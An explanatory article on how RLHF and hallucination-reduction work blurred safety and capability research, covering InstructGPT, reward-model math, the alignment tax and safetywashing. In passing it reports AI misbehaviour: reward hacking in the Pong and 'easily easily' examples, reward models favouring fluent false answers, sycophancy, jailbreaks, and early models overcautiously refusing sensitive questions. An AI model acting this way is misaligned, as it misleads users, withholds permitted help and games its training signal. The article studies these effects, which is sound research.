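# RLHF and Hallucination Reduction: Safety Research That Also Made AI More Capable

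## What are safety research and capability research, and why separate them?

Safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, while capability research aims to make them able to do more. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, two well-known lines of safety work on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also helped turn those models into mass-market products. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score highly according to a second model, itself trained to predict human preferences. The other is reducing hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. Both are failure-reduction research, meaning research whose stated aim is to make harmful, false or otherwise bad outputs rarer.

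RLHF had commercial uses early on. In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained further with RLHF. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research (research on making a system act as people intend) to its product. That product was an interface that gave paying customers access to GPT-3, and it was the only one OpenAI sold at the time, according to Fortune (2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By 2026, CTV News reported, OpenAI counted more than one billion active users and more than two million business customers. It is harder to determine how much of that growth RLHF caused.

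### What a base model does

Both lines of work start from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text and not yet trained to act as an assistant. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains to non-specialists how such a model works. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. After the words "The study found that", it might give "participants" a probability of 8% and "women" 6%. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the model processes trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable.

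This procedure does not reward the model for helping anyone. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model produced more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. That was a reasonable prediction, since a line like that on a web page could easily come from a list of exercises, but it was worthless as an answer. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is a very different job from doing what a user wants.

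Other failures have the same cause. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin. GPT-3 responded that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and that the ball would bounce off. They chose the question for illustration and had not first prompted GPT-3 to act as a question-answerer, so the example is little evidence of how common such errors were. A base model can also continue a hateful text with more hate, or a conspiracy theory with more of the theory, because the web contains plenty of both.

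In each case, training rewarded the model for resembling existing text, only some of which is helpful, true and decent. Fixing this problem tends to make a model both more useful and less harmful, which accounts for much of the difficulty of sorting the research into safety and capability.

Developers have several remedies. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on example answers that people have written or chosen. In RLHF, they also train a reward model on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use its scores as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they instead base the reward on an automatic check, such as comparing the output with a known answer or running a test suite.

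When a model stops making false statements, its accuracy, abstention, calibration or honesty may have changed. Accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Calibration is how closely its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. Honesty is reporting what the model represents as true, whether or not it is true. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and makes up answers to the other 30. If it learns to abstain on those 30, its false statements fall to zero but its accuracy stays at 70%, because it has learned no new facts. If it instead learns the 30 missing facts, its false statements also fall to zero and its accuracy rises to 100%.

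### A list that settles part of the dispute

General capabilities are abilities that help across most tasks, such as reasoning, planning and following instructions. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists many of them in a questionnaire for researchers who write safety papers. Researchers are asked whether their work improves anything on the list, which includes prediction, classification, efficiency, reasoning, planning and self-improvement. The list also includes "helpfulness", "informativeness" and "executing clear instructions".

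Because the list includes those entries, a method that makes a model follow instructions helpfully improves general capabilities by definition. Ouyang and colleagues use a different list, taken from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), under which a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness is then one of the aims of alignment, so the same measured gain counts as an advance in alignment even though the first list classes it as an advance in capability.

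Neither list is wrong, but some of the disagreement over RLHF is about whether one word belongs under safety or capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika also don't judge research as good or bad just because it matches an item on their list. They hold that capabilities are neither good nor bad in themselves, since a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

### Ability, usefulness and commercial value

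Even with an agreed list, the claim that RLHF made models "more capable" can mean that it increased their ability, their usefulness or their commercial value. A model's ability is what it can do at its best, with careful prompting and several attempts if needed. Its usefulness is what an ordinary person gets from it by asking normally. Its commercial value is what customers will pay for it, minus what it costs to run and the trouble it causes.

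InstructGPT shows how much the first two can differ. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, though hardly anyone would conclude that the smaller model knew more. OpenAI suggested that RLHF "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out by prompting, because the extra training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training and so left little room to teach the model anything new. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a small amount of well-chosen training might still teach a model something.

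The boundary is also unclear in places. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 answered one question about a piece of computer code roughly half the time, and that InstructGPT handled such questions more reliably. GPT-3 already had the ability, but not dependably. It is not obvious whether a rise from half the time to nearly always would count as new ability or only as new usefulness, and the difference may not matter much to someone who wants to hand over a whole task.

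Commercial value can change independently of both safety and capability. A model with a hundredth of the parameters is far cheaper to run, so it may be worth more to a company than its usefulness alone suggests. A chatbot that never insults a customer is easier to sell even if it solves no new problem. One argument against alignment research conflates the three. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, call it "alignment as business alignment". According to this argument, what companies describe as alignment with human values is just alignment with customers' preferences about summaries, copy editing and code completion. They list it among the "dubious" intuitive arguments that they think only measurement can settle.

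Distinguishing ability, usefulness and commercial value matters most when asking how soon powerful AI systems will arrive. A gain in ability brings them nearer directly, while gains in usefulness and commercial value do so indirectly, by attracting the users, revenue and investment that fund the next, larger model.

### Externalities, taxes and differential progress

A capability externality is a gain in general capabilities that safety research produces as a side effect. For example, when researchers train a model on users' preferences to make it behave better, the model also becomes more capable in general, because users prefer smarter answers.

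The alignment tax is the performance developers give up, or the extra cost they take on, to make a model behave as intended. After RLHF, for instance, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum with much discussion of AI safety, counts developers' time and extra computation as well as lost performance. Its scale runs from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a tax so high that the system loses all of its performance when it is aligned.

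The tax can also be negative, meaning that performance improves. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* tested models with and without a prompt meant to make them behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. In one experiment, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models of 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On another test, LAMBADA, the prompt slightly lowered performance regardless of model size. The tax therefore depends on the model and the test as well as the method.

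The same capability gain can be called a negative alignment tax, a phrase used by people who tend to welcome it, or a capability externality, used by people who tend to worry about it. OpenAI wanted a low alignment tax because developers are less likely to adopt a method that makes models worse at tasks people care about. Hendrycks and Mazeika take both concerns into account. Their questionnaire marks a method down if it trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic utility, since competition will then push the method aside, but also if it improves general capabilities. A method does well on both items if it leaves capabilities roughly unchanged.

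Differential safety progress means improving safety by more than general capabilities improve. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of adversarial training, in which researchers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. The classifier becomes harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures, so safety improves while capability declines. They note that in 2022, most image classifiers in real use went without adversarial training because of its drawbacks. Progress can also be differential when capabilities stay the same, or even when they improve somewhat (a capability externality), as long as safety improves more. They suggest that more cautious researchers aim to leave general capabilities roughly unchanged.

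### The worst case and the average case

The simplest proposal is to separate safety research from capability research by the kind of performance each targets. Safety research would target worst-case performance, which is how badly a system can do on the rarest or most hostile inputs. Capability research would target average-case performance, which is how well the system does on typical inputs.

Ren and colleagues use two analogies to illustrate how a system can become more robust without becoming more capable. A person who becomes more resistant to poison does not become noticeably more intelligent, and a program that withstands fuzzing, in which an attacker bombards it with malformed input, does not become faster or easier to maintain. They also present the opposing argument that a lack of robustness has kept driverless cars from wide use, so making them robust would make them more capable.

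By the proposal's worst-case rule, a good part of the InstructGPT work that OpenAI presented as alignment research counts as capability research. The requests used to train the model came largely from OpenAI's customers and were ordinary. Among those used to train the reward model, nearly half asked for some piece of writing, and about one in nine asked for brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues mention having people search for the model's worst behavior and add what they find to the training data, but only as an idea for later work.

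### What depends on the sorting

Funding is the most obvious reason to separate safety research from capability research. Grantmakers set money aside for safety, and Ren and colleagues point out that this gives researchers a reason to describe capability work as safety work. Companies have a similar reason when the public or regulators are watching. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capabilities as progress on safety. This can happen unintentionally, because benchmarks labeled "safety" influence where effort and funding go, whatever they measure. If a safety grant pays for work that companies would have done anyway, less money is left for other safety problems.

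Ren and colleagues argue that work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher often gets credit as safety research by default, even when it would be an ordinary capability paper with different authors and some reframing.

How researchers classify a method also affects how they publish it. They have good reason to share a method they think mainly prevents harm, but some reason to delay publication or withhold details if they think it mainly speeds up AI development. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to argue against their own work by naming a way it could speed up progress in general capabilities.

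Many people enter safety research because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If their work brings such systems closer and leaves less time to prepare for them, it may do more harm than good by their own standards. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that safety agendas can sometimes have this effect. This worry depends on the view that faster progress is dangerous on balance, which not everyone accepts. The concerns about money and credit do not depend on that view, since a funder who is relaxed about the pace of AI still wants to know whether a safety grant improved safety.

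## How does RLHF work, and why does it train harmlessness and usefulness together?

RLHF replaces a written definition of good behavior with a prediction of which behavior people would choose. It suits tasks where a person can recognize a good result but can't easily define one in code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes to earn more of it. A programmer could write a simple reward for scrambling an egg, but the robot would often find a way to earn it without doing what people wanted. The paper linked this problem to the concern that AI systems might pursue objectives at odds with human values, so the method had a safety motive from the start.

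### From video games to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

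People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, which made the method affordable. Training on one Atari game cost roughly $36 in labor at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing. But when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, the learned reward for Pong sometimes captured only part of the goal. The system then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

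*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Labelers picked the best of four outputs. The model learned to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style from about 5,000 of these choices. Training it to summarize took 60,000 choices and worked less well, because the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts and found 26 accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before the training. But labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were looking for copied sentences as a shortcut to checking accuracy.

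In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked more closely with their labelers, who agreed with the researchers' own choices 77% of the time. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues then created InstructGPT by extending the method from summaries to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for.

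Paul Christiano worked on all four projects and describes his motive in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He did not expect basic RLHF to solve alignment, because people may be unable to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system could behave well until it suddenly causes harm that nobody can stop in time. He hoped to address such problems with more complex methods, such as iterated amplification, in which people judge difficult work with the help of AI systems, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. These methods also learn from slow, expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical. He wanted a working version of basic RLHF so that people could build and test the more complex methods.

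Three years before ChatGPT, Ziegler and colleagues called their work applying RLHF to language models important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, they argued that supervised training can't correct the mistakes a model makes when it generates its own text. They also thought it was hard to define the goal of a conversation without involving the person in it. Stiennon and colleagues later wrote that a summarizer's made-up facts were fairly low-risk and easy to spot, but that mistakes would become subtler and more dangerous as AI took on more important tasks.

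### The three steps

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly by testing how well they could identify harmful outputs. The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, which are the requests or other text that a user enters. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, using supervised fine-tuning.

The second step used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine model-generated answers from best to worst, which produced between six and 36 pairs of answers to compare. The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters that Ouyang and colleagues altered to output a single number instead of text.

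The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, all from customers. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step needed no new human labels. Developers can repeat the second and third steps with answers from the improved model, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from models that had only been through the first step.

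### From comparisons to a score

To train the reward model, researchers need a way to turn choices into numbers. Let x be a prompt, A the answer that the labeler preferred and B the other answer. The reward model gives them the scores r(x, A) and r(x, B). Its error on this pair, known as the loss, is:

loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

The function σ converts any number into a probability, using the formula σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718. Here it gives the reward model's predicted probability that a person would prefer A. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives 88%. The loss is the negative natural logarithm (log) of this probability, so it is close to zero when the reward model confidently predicted the right choice and large when it confidently predicted the wrong one. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs. Chess rating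 systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would leave it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores until the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. Because the scores can be shifted this way, no particular score marks the point at which an answer becomes unsafe.

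In the third step, the model learns to maximize this quantity:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here x is again a prompt, and y is an answer written by the model in training. This model gives y the probability π(y|x), and the starting model, before reinforcement learning, gave it the probability π₀(y|x). The number β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For example, if training has made an answer ten times as likely as before, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. The average is over the prompts and the model's answers to them. Training for the final version of InstructGPT also included a term that rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, which reduced the drop in its scores on standard tests.

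According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model's answers varied and keeps them similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. Ziegler and colleagues found that, without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily". The penalty discourages every change, safe or unsafe, in proportion to how far it departs from the starting model.

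The same procedure that trains a model to follow people's preferences can train it to do the opposite, fluently, if the reward is reversed. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward while the model still stayed close to natural language. Their instructions had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

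### Why one label mixes safety with usefulness

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether they can safely take ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot might explain, in warm, well-organized paragraphs, that ibuprofen is fine with food, which is wrong. A correct answer could be plain: "No. Together they can cause serious bleeding. Ask your pharmacist what to take instead."

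The reward model might at first score the fluent answer 1 and the plain answer 0. It predicts only a 27% chance that a labeler will prefer the plain one. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss is about 1.3, and training raises the plain answer's score relative to the fluent one's. Once the plain answer is two points ahead, the loss falls to about 0.13.

The labeler could have preferred the plain answer for several reasons. It is true, easier to read and less likely to injure someone, and it tells the user whether the drug is safe, which is what they asked. The label records only that one answer was preferred to the other. If the reward model scores the plain answer two points higher, the whole lead might come from avoiding harm, or half a point each might come from avoiding harm, accuracy, clarity and obedience. The loss is the same in both cases, and it would be the same if the reward model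 had merely learned to prefer short answers and gave the same two-point lead.

A labeler who doesn't know how the two drugs interact may choose the fluent answer instead. Training would then push the model toward dangerous advice as strongly as a correct choice would have pushed the model away from it.

More comparisons help to some extent. If the data include clear answers that are false and clumsy answers that are true, the reward model can learn how much clarity and accuracy each affect people's choices. But it still produces a single number, and the labels don't show which part of that number reflects safety. In medical questions, false answers are so often the harmful ones that even many comparisons might not separate accuracy from harm. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that if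 choices come from a mixture of different reward functions, the choices alone are not enough to recover those functions.

Real reward models have also favored fluent answers that contain errors. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested their reward models on pairs of answers in which researchers had already chosen the better one. One question was about how US presidential elections work. The better answer was an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The worse one was detailed and polished but contained errors, such as a total of 270 electors instead of 538. The reward models scored the worse answer much higher. They chose correctly on 86% of the pairs, but all three of their confident mistakes were of this kind. Part of the failure may be due to the fact that people wrote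 the election answers, while the reward models were trained only on answers written by models.

Instructions to labelers can change how much weight they give to helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it "really" cared about. In the evaluations, labelers also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contained made-up facts or harmful advice. These labels distinguished some of the qualities, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings.

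Comparisons also leave out how much better one answer is than another. Bai and colleagues let people indicate how strong each preference was, but used this only to discard the weakest ones. They weighted the rest equally, so a choice between a dangerous answer and a safe one could count as much as a choice between a dull answer and a lively one.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule, when the data omits the reasons for people's choices. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other possible answers. The proof covers an ideal case with unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs of answers and a reward model that can assign any scores.

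In one hypothetical example, a college admissions chatbot has users who mostly come from wealthy families. These users slightly prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. RLHF then trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is a small improvement for most users and a serious loss for those who need the money. The same could happen with physical harm, since an answer that is slightly more pleasant for 95% of users and disastrous for the other 5% could win 95% of comparisons.

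### Why rare failures get little weight

The objective in the third step is an average over prompts, so a failure matters in proportion to how often it occurs. If one prompt in a million triggers a serious failure, a random sample of 31,000 prompts, the number used for InstructGPT, has about a 97% chance of containing none. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the failure, the sample would contain about three. Raising the model's score on those prompts by ten points would raise the average by 0.001, a tenth of the gain from raising the score of every answer by 0.01, perhaps through slightly better phrasing.

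The reward model has the same problem, since it can penalize a rare failure only if its training prepared it to recognize one. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compared models on several kinds of bad output, including violent content and harmful advice. Some kinds came up so rarely in response to customers' prompts that the researchers found no statistically significant differences between models.

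Training on common cases can still improve behavior in uncommon ones. InstructGPT followed some non-English instructions even though more than 96% of its training data was in English, and harmlessness might spread in the same way. But average behavior isn't enough to tell whether it has, and hostile users will look for cases where it hasn't. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they had essentially focused on average-case behavior, and suggested that penalizing bad answers more heavily might improve the worst outputs. Christiano, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, says he is particularly excited about work on failures that are rare relative to the amount of fine-tuning data.

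### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Asking about helpfulness and harm separately can make the labels more informative. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, people asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, people tried to provoke bad behavior, such as by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer so that training could steer the model away from it. The initial data contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

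Reward models trained only on the helpfulness data or only on the harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other set. They would have been right about half the time if helpfulness and harmlessness were unrelated. They did worse because the two often conflict in this data. For example, the answer that helps most with a bank robbery is usually also the most harmful. The conflict comes partly from how Anthropic collected the data, since people were deliberately making harmful requests. In the warfarin example, the more helpful answer is also the safer one.

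Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data could do well on both, especially if the models were large. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that the reward model may first classify a request as harmful or harmless and then score the answers accordingly. That would take some ability, and they describe aligned behavior as "just another capability".

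Separate labels also led many models at an earlier stage of the project to respond to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing was usually enough to get a good harmlessness score, and it was easier to learn than being helpful. Because labelers had picked the worse answer in each pair, the data contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request, such as one that explains the danger and tries to change the person's mind. Using more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning partly fixed this.

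The separation was also incomplete. The helpfulness labels still combined accuracy, clarity and obedience. Anthropic told labelers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the labelers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Anthropic also trained one reward model on both sets of labels, which again gave each answer a single score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost information from the same Anthropic data. Their reward model estimated a range of scores for each answer, and the range was wider where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Penalizing wide ranges made the model much less likely to prefer harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

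Researchers can also use separate data to train one model for helpfulness alone and another for both aims, then compare them. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that in earlier experiments of this kind, the model trained for both was significantly more harmless. The project then used people's comparisons to train a helpful model and feedback from an AI system to make it harmless.

In 2025 and 2026, preference training was usually one stage of a longer process. Developers still began with supervised fine-tuning, but AI models had taken over much of the comparing and scoring, often by following written rules. Some developers used direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. This method uses the same kind of comparison, so its labels can also mix safety and usefulness. For mathematics and programming, developers relied heavily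 on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward can depend on correctness alone. Preferences remained important for things that couldn't be checked automatically, such as tone or whether to refuse a request.

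## What did RLHF change in the models?

The clearest early measurements of RLHF's effects come from OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. The model is long out of date, but OpenAI compared versions of GPT-3 that differed only in their later training, so the results show what that training changed.

### InstructGPT's gains in usefulness and safety

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and tested it on requests from customers who had contributed no training data. Labelers preferred the largest version's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. Part of that lead came from GPT-3's dependence on good prompting. When Ouyang and colleagues added examples of following instructions to GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71%. Labelers still preferred the 1.3 billion parameter version's answers to GPT-3's, even when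 GPT-3 had those examples.

Supervised fine-tuning also accounted for some of the improvement. Labelers liked InstructGPT most, followed by a version with only supervised fine-tuning, then GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, then plain GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT to the supervised version about 73% of the time, so training on human comparisons added a good deal to training on example answers.

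The choice of training data mattered too. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time. Such collections favor tasks that a program can score, such as classification, while most of OpenAI's customers wanted writing or brainstorming.

These figures could have reflected the tastes of the 40 or so contractors who supplied the training data. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a second group of labelers, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But the second group came from the same hiring companies, so the result is weak evidence of what people in general prefer.

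The reductions in harm were smaller and less consistent:

| What OpenAI measured | Change from GPT-3 to InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Labelers' preference | InstructGPT preferred 85% of the time |
| Labelers' preference, with examples in GPT-3's prompt | InstructGPT preferred 71% of the time |
| Made-up content when working from a supplied text | Fell from 41% to 21% of answers |
| Toxic output when the prompt asked for respect | Fell by about 25% |
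| Toxic output with no such request | About the same |
| Toxic output when the prompt asked for it | Much higher |
| Bias on two standard tests | No improvement |

Preference rates and error rates are different quantities, so the table can't show how many times larger one gain was than the other. Still, the preference for InstructGPT on ordinary requests was large, and only one harm measure improved by a comparable amount.

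Measuring made-up content is also a way of measuring usefulness. The measure covers tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the text the user supplied. A summary with invented facts is a bad summary whether or not it hurts anyone. But fewer inventions can explain only a little of the 85%, because summarizing, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text together made up less than 9% of the customer requests in the reward model's data.

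The toxicity results seem to reflect obedience more than harmlessness. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and more toxic when told to be toxic, which is what better instruction-following would produce. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that, in most cases, they followed users' instructions even if doing so could cause harm.

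The model with only supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic of OpenAI's models, but labelers liked its answers least on the toxicity test. OpenAI suspected that many of them were very short or garbled, and a model can score well on toxicity if it says almost nothing.

OpenAI had no overall measure of harm to compare with the overall preference score. Early in the project, labelers judged whether each answer was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the answer. It used the narrower checks in the table instead. InstructGPT may therefore have become safer in ways that nobody measured, but the published evidence is much stronger for usefulness than for safety.

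### The alignment tax and the cost of training

The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on four standard tests, a drop in performance called an alignment tax. The tests covered answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), reading comprehension that requires arithmetic (DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and translating French into English.

To reduce the tax, OpenAI mixed in the extra training on ordinary text described earlier. This improved the results on all the tests and barely affected labelers' preferences. InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind on the other three tests. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

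RLHF took little computation compared with the original training. Ouyang and colleagues measure computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of work at a million billion operations per second. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, about 0.13% of that, and its reinforcement learning took 60, about 1.6%. The team concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model, which is advice a company could accept for purely commercial reasons.

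A few months later, Bai and colleagues found that RLHF could also improve a model's abilities. They tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters on general knowledge, science questions, trivia and text completion. RLHF lowered the average scores of models below roughly 10 billion parameters, in some cases severely, but raised those of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. Their answer to whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no".

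Size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI reported an alignment tax with models of up to 175 billion parameters. The two companies also used different data and mostly different tests. Bai and colleagues note that their human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made it better suited to large models than to small ones. Their gain appeared when the model saw only the question and disappeared when the prompt also contained a few solved examples.

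### Did RLHF add ability or expose it?

The gain disappeared when both versions saw examples, which suggests that RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use. If it had taught the large models new facts or skills, they should have kept their lead. Bai and colleagues ask whether RLHF teaches new skills or focuses a model on part of what it could already do, a question they call "subtle, perhaps ill-defined".

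Their programming experiment gives the same impression. They applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, using conversations that contained hardly any code. The large models got better at writing programs, even when allowed up to 100 attempts at each problem. But a model without RLHF did slightly better still when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), also now historical, provides a more direct comparison. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and school exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from its original training.

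On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions and popular sayings, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but it did much better after RLHF. Since RLHF hardly changed the exam scores, the base model most likely already had most of the relevant knowledge but often repeated the popular error. OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data included TruthfulQA questions, so part of the gain could have come from the model having seen them.

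The base model was well calibrated on a sample of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, but later training made it significantly less so. This was a loss of safety for anyone deciding when to trust the model, with no visible change in its knowledge. Later models have shown a similar pattern. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their trained descendants. They found that the chosen answer's lead over the runner-up, measured in log-odds, was two to twenty times as large after later training. On three of their four sets of questions, accuracy changed by only a few percentage points.

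The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model's abilities come almost entirely from its original training, while alignment teaches it which style and format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters have meant different things by it. Some point to how little data a model needs to adapt, others to how few parameters have to change. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of further training, which would be odd if the ability were already complete.

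The mathematics of RLHF shows why the two sides are hard to separate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to the training objective given earlier, which balances reward against drift from the starting model:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π*(y|x) is the probability that the ideally trained model gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. As before, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Training multiplies the old probabilities, so RLHF can make an answer more or less likely only if the starting model could already give it.

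But with β at 0.1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rivals by about 22,000. An answer that the starting model gave once in 22,000 tries would then appear about half the time, and few users would say the starting model could give it.

Real training falls short of this ideal, partly because the model has to produce a good answer before the reward can reinforce it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learned a new action once that action had won in enough groups of attempts. The researchers could calculate the required number in advance, and it held across model sizes.

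### What newer research has found

By 2025 and 2026, most research on this question had moved from RLHF to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can count correct answers. A common test gives both the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. If training only makes a model more reliable, the trained model should do better on first attempts, but the base model should catch up with enough tries.

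*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes a 2025 study which concluded that the base model sets the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model solved each one at least once in 64 tries, though some of those successes may have been lucky. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of one project, training raised first-attempt accuracy by about two percentage points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three.

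*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that setting the first two tokens of a base model's answer can make it perform nearly as well as its trained counterpart.

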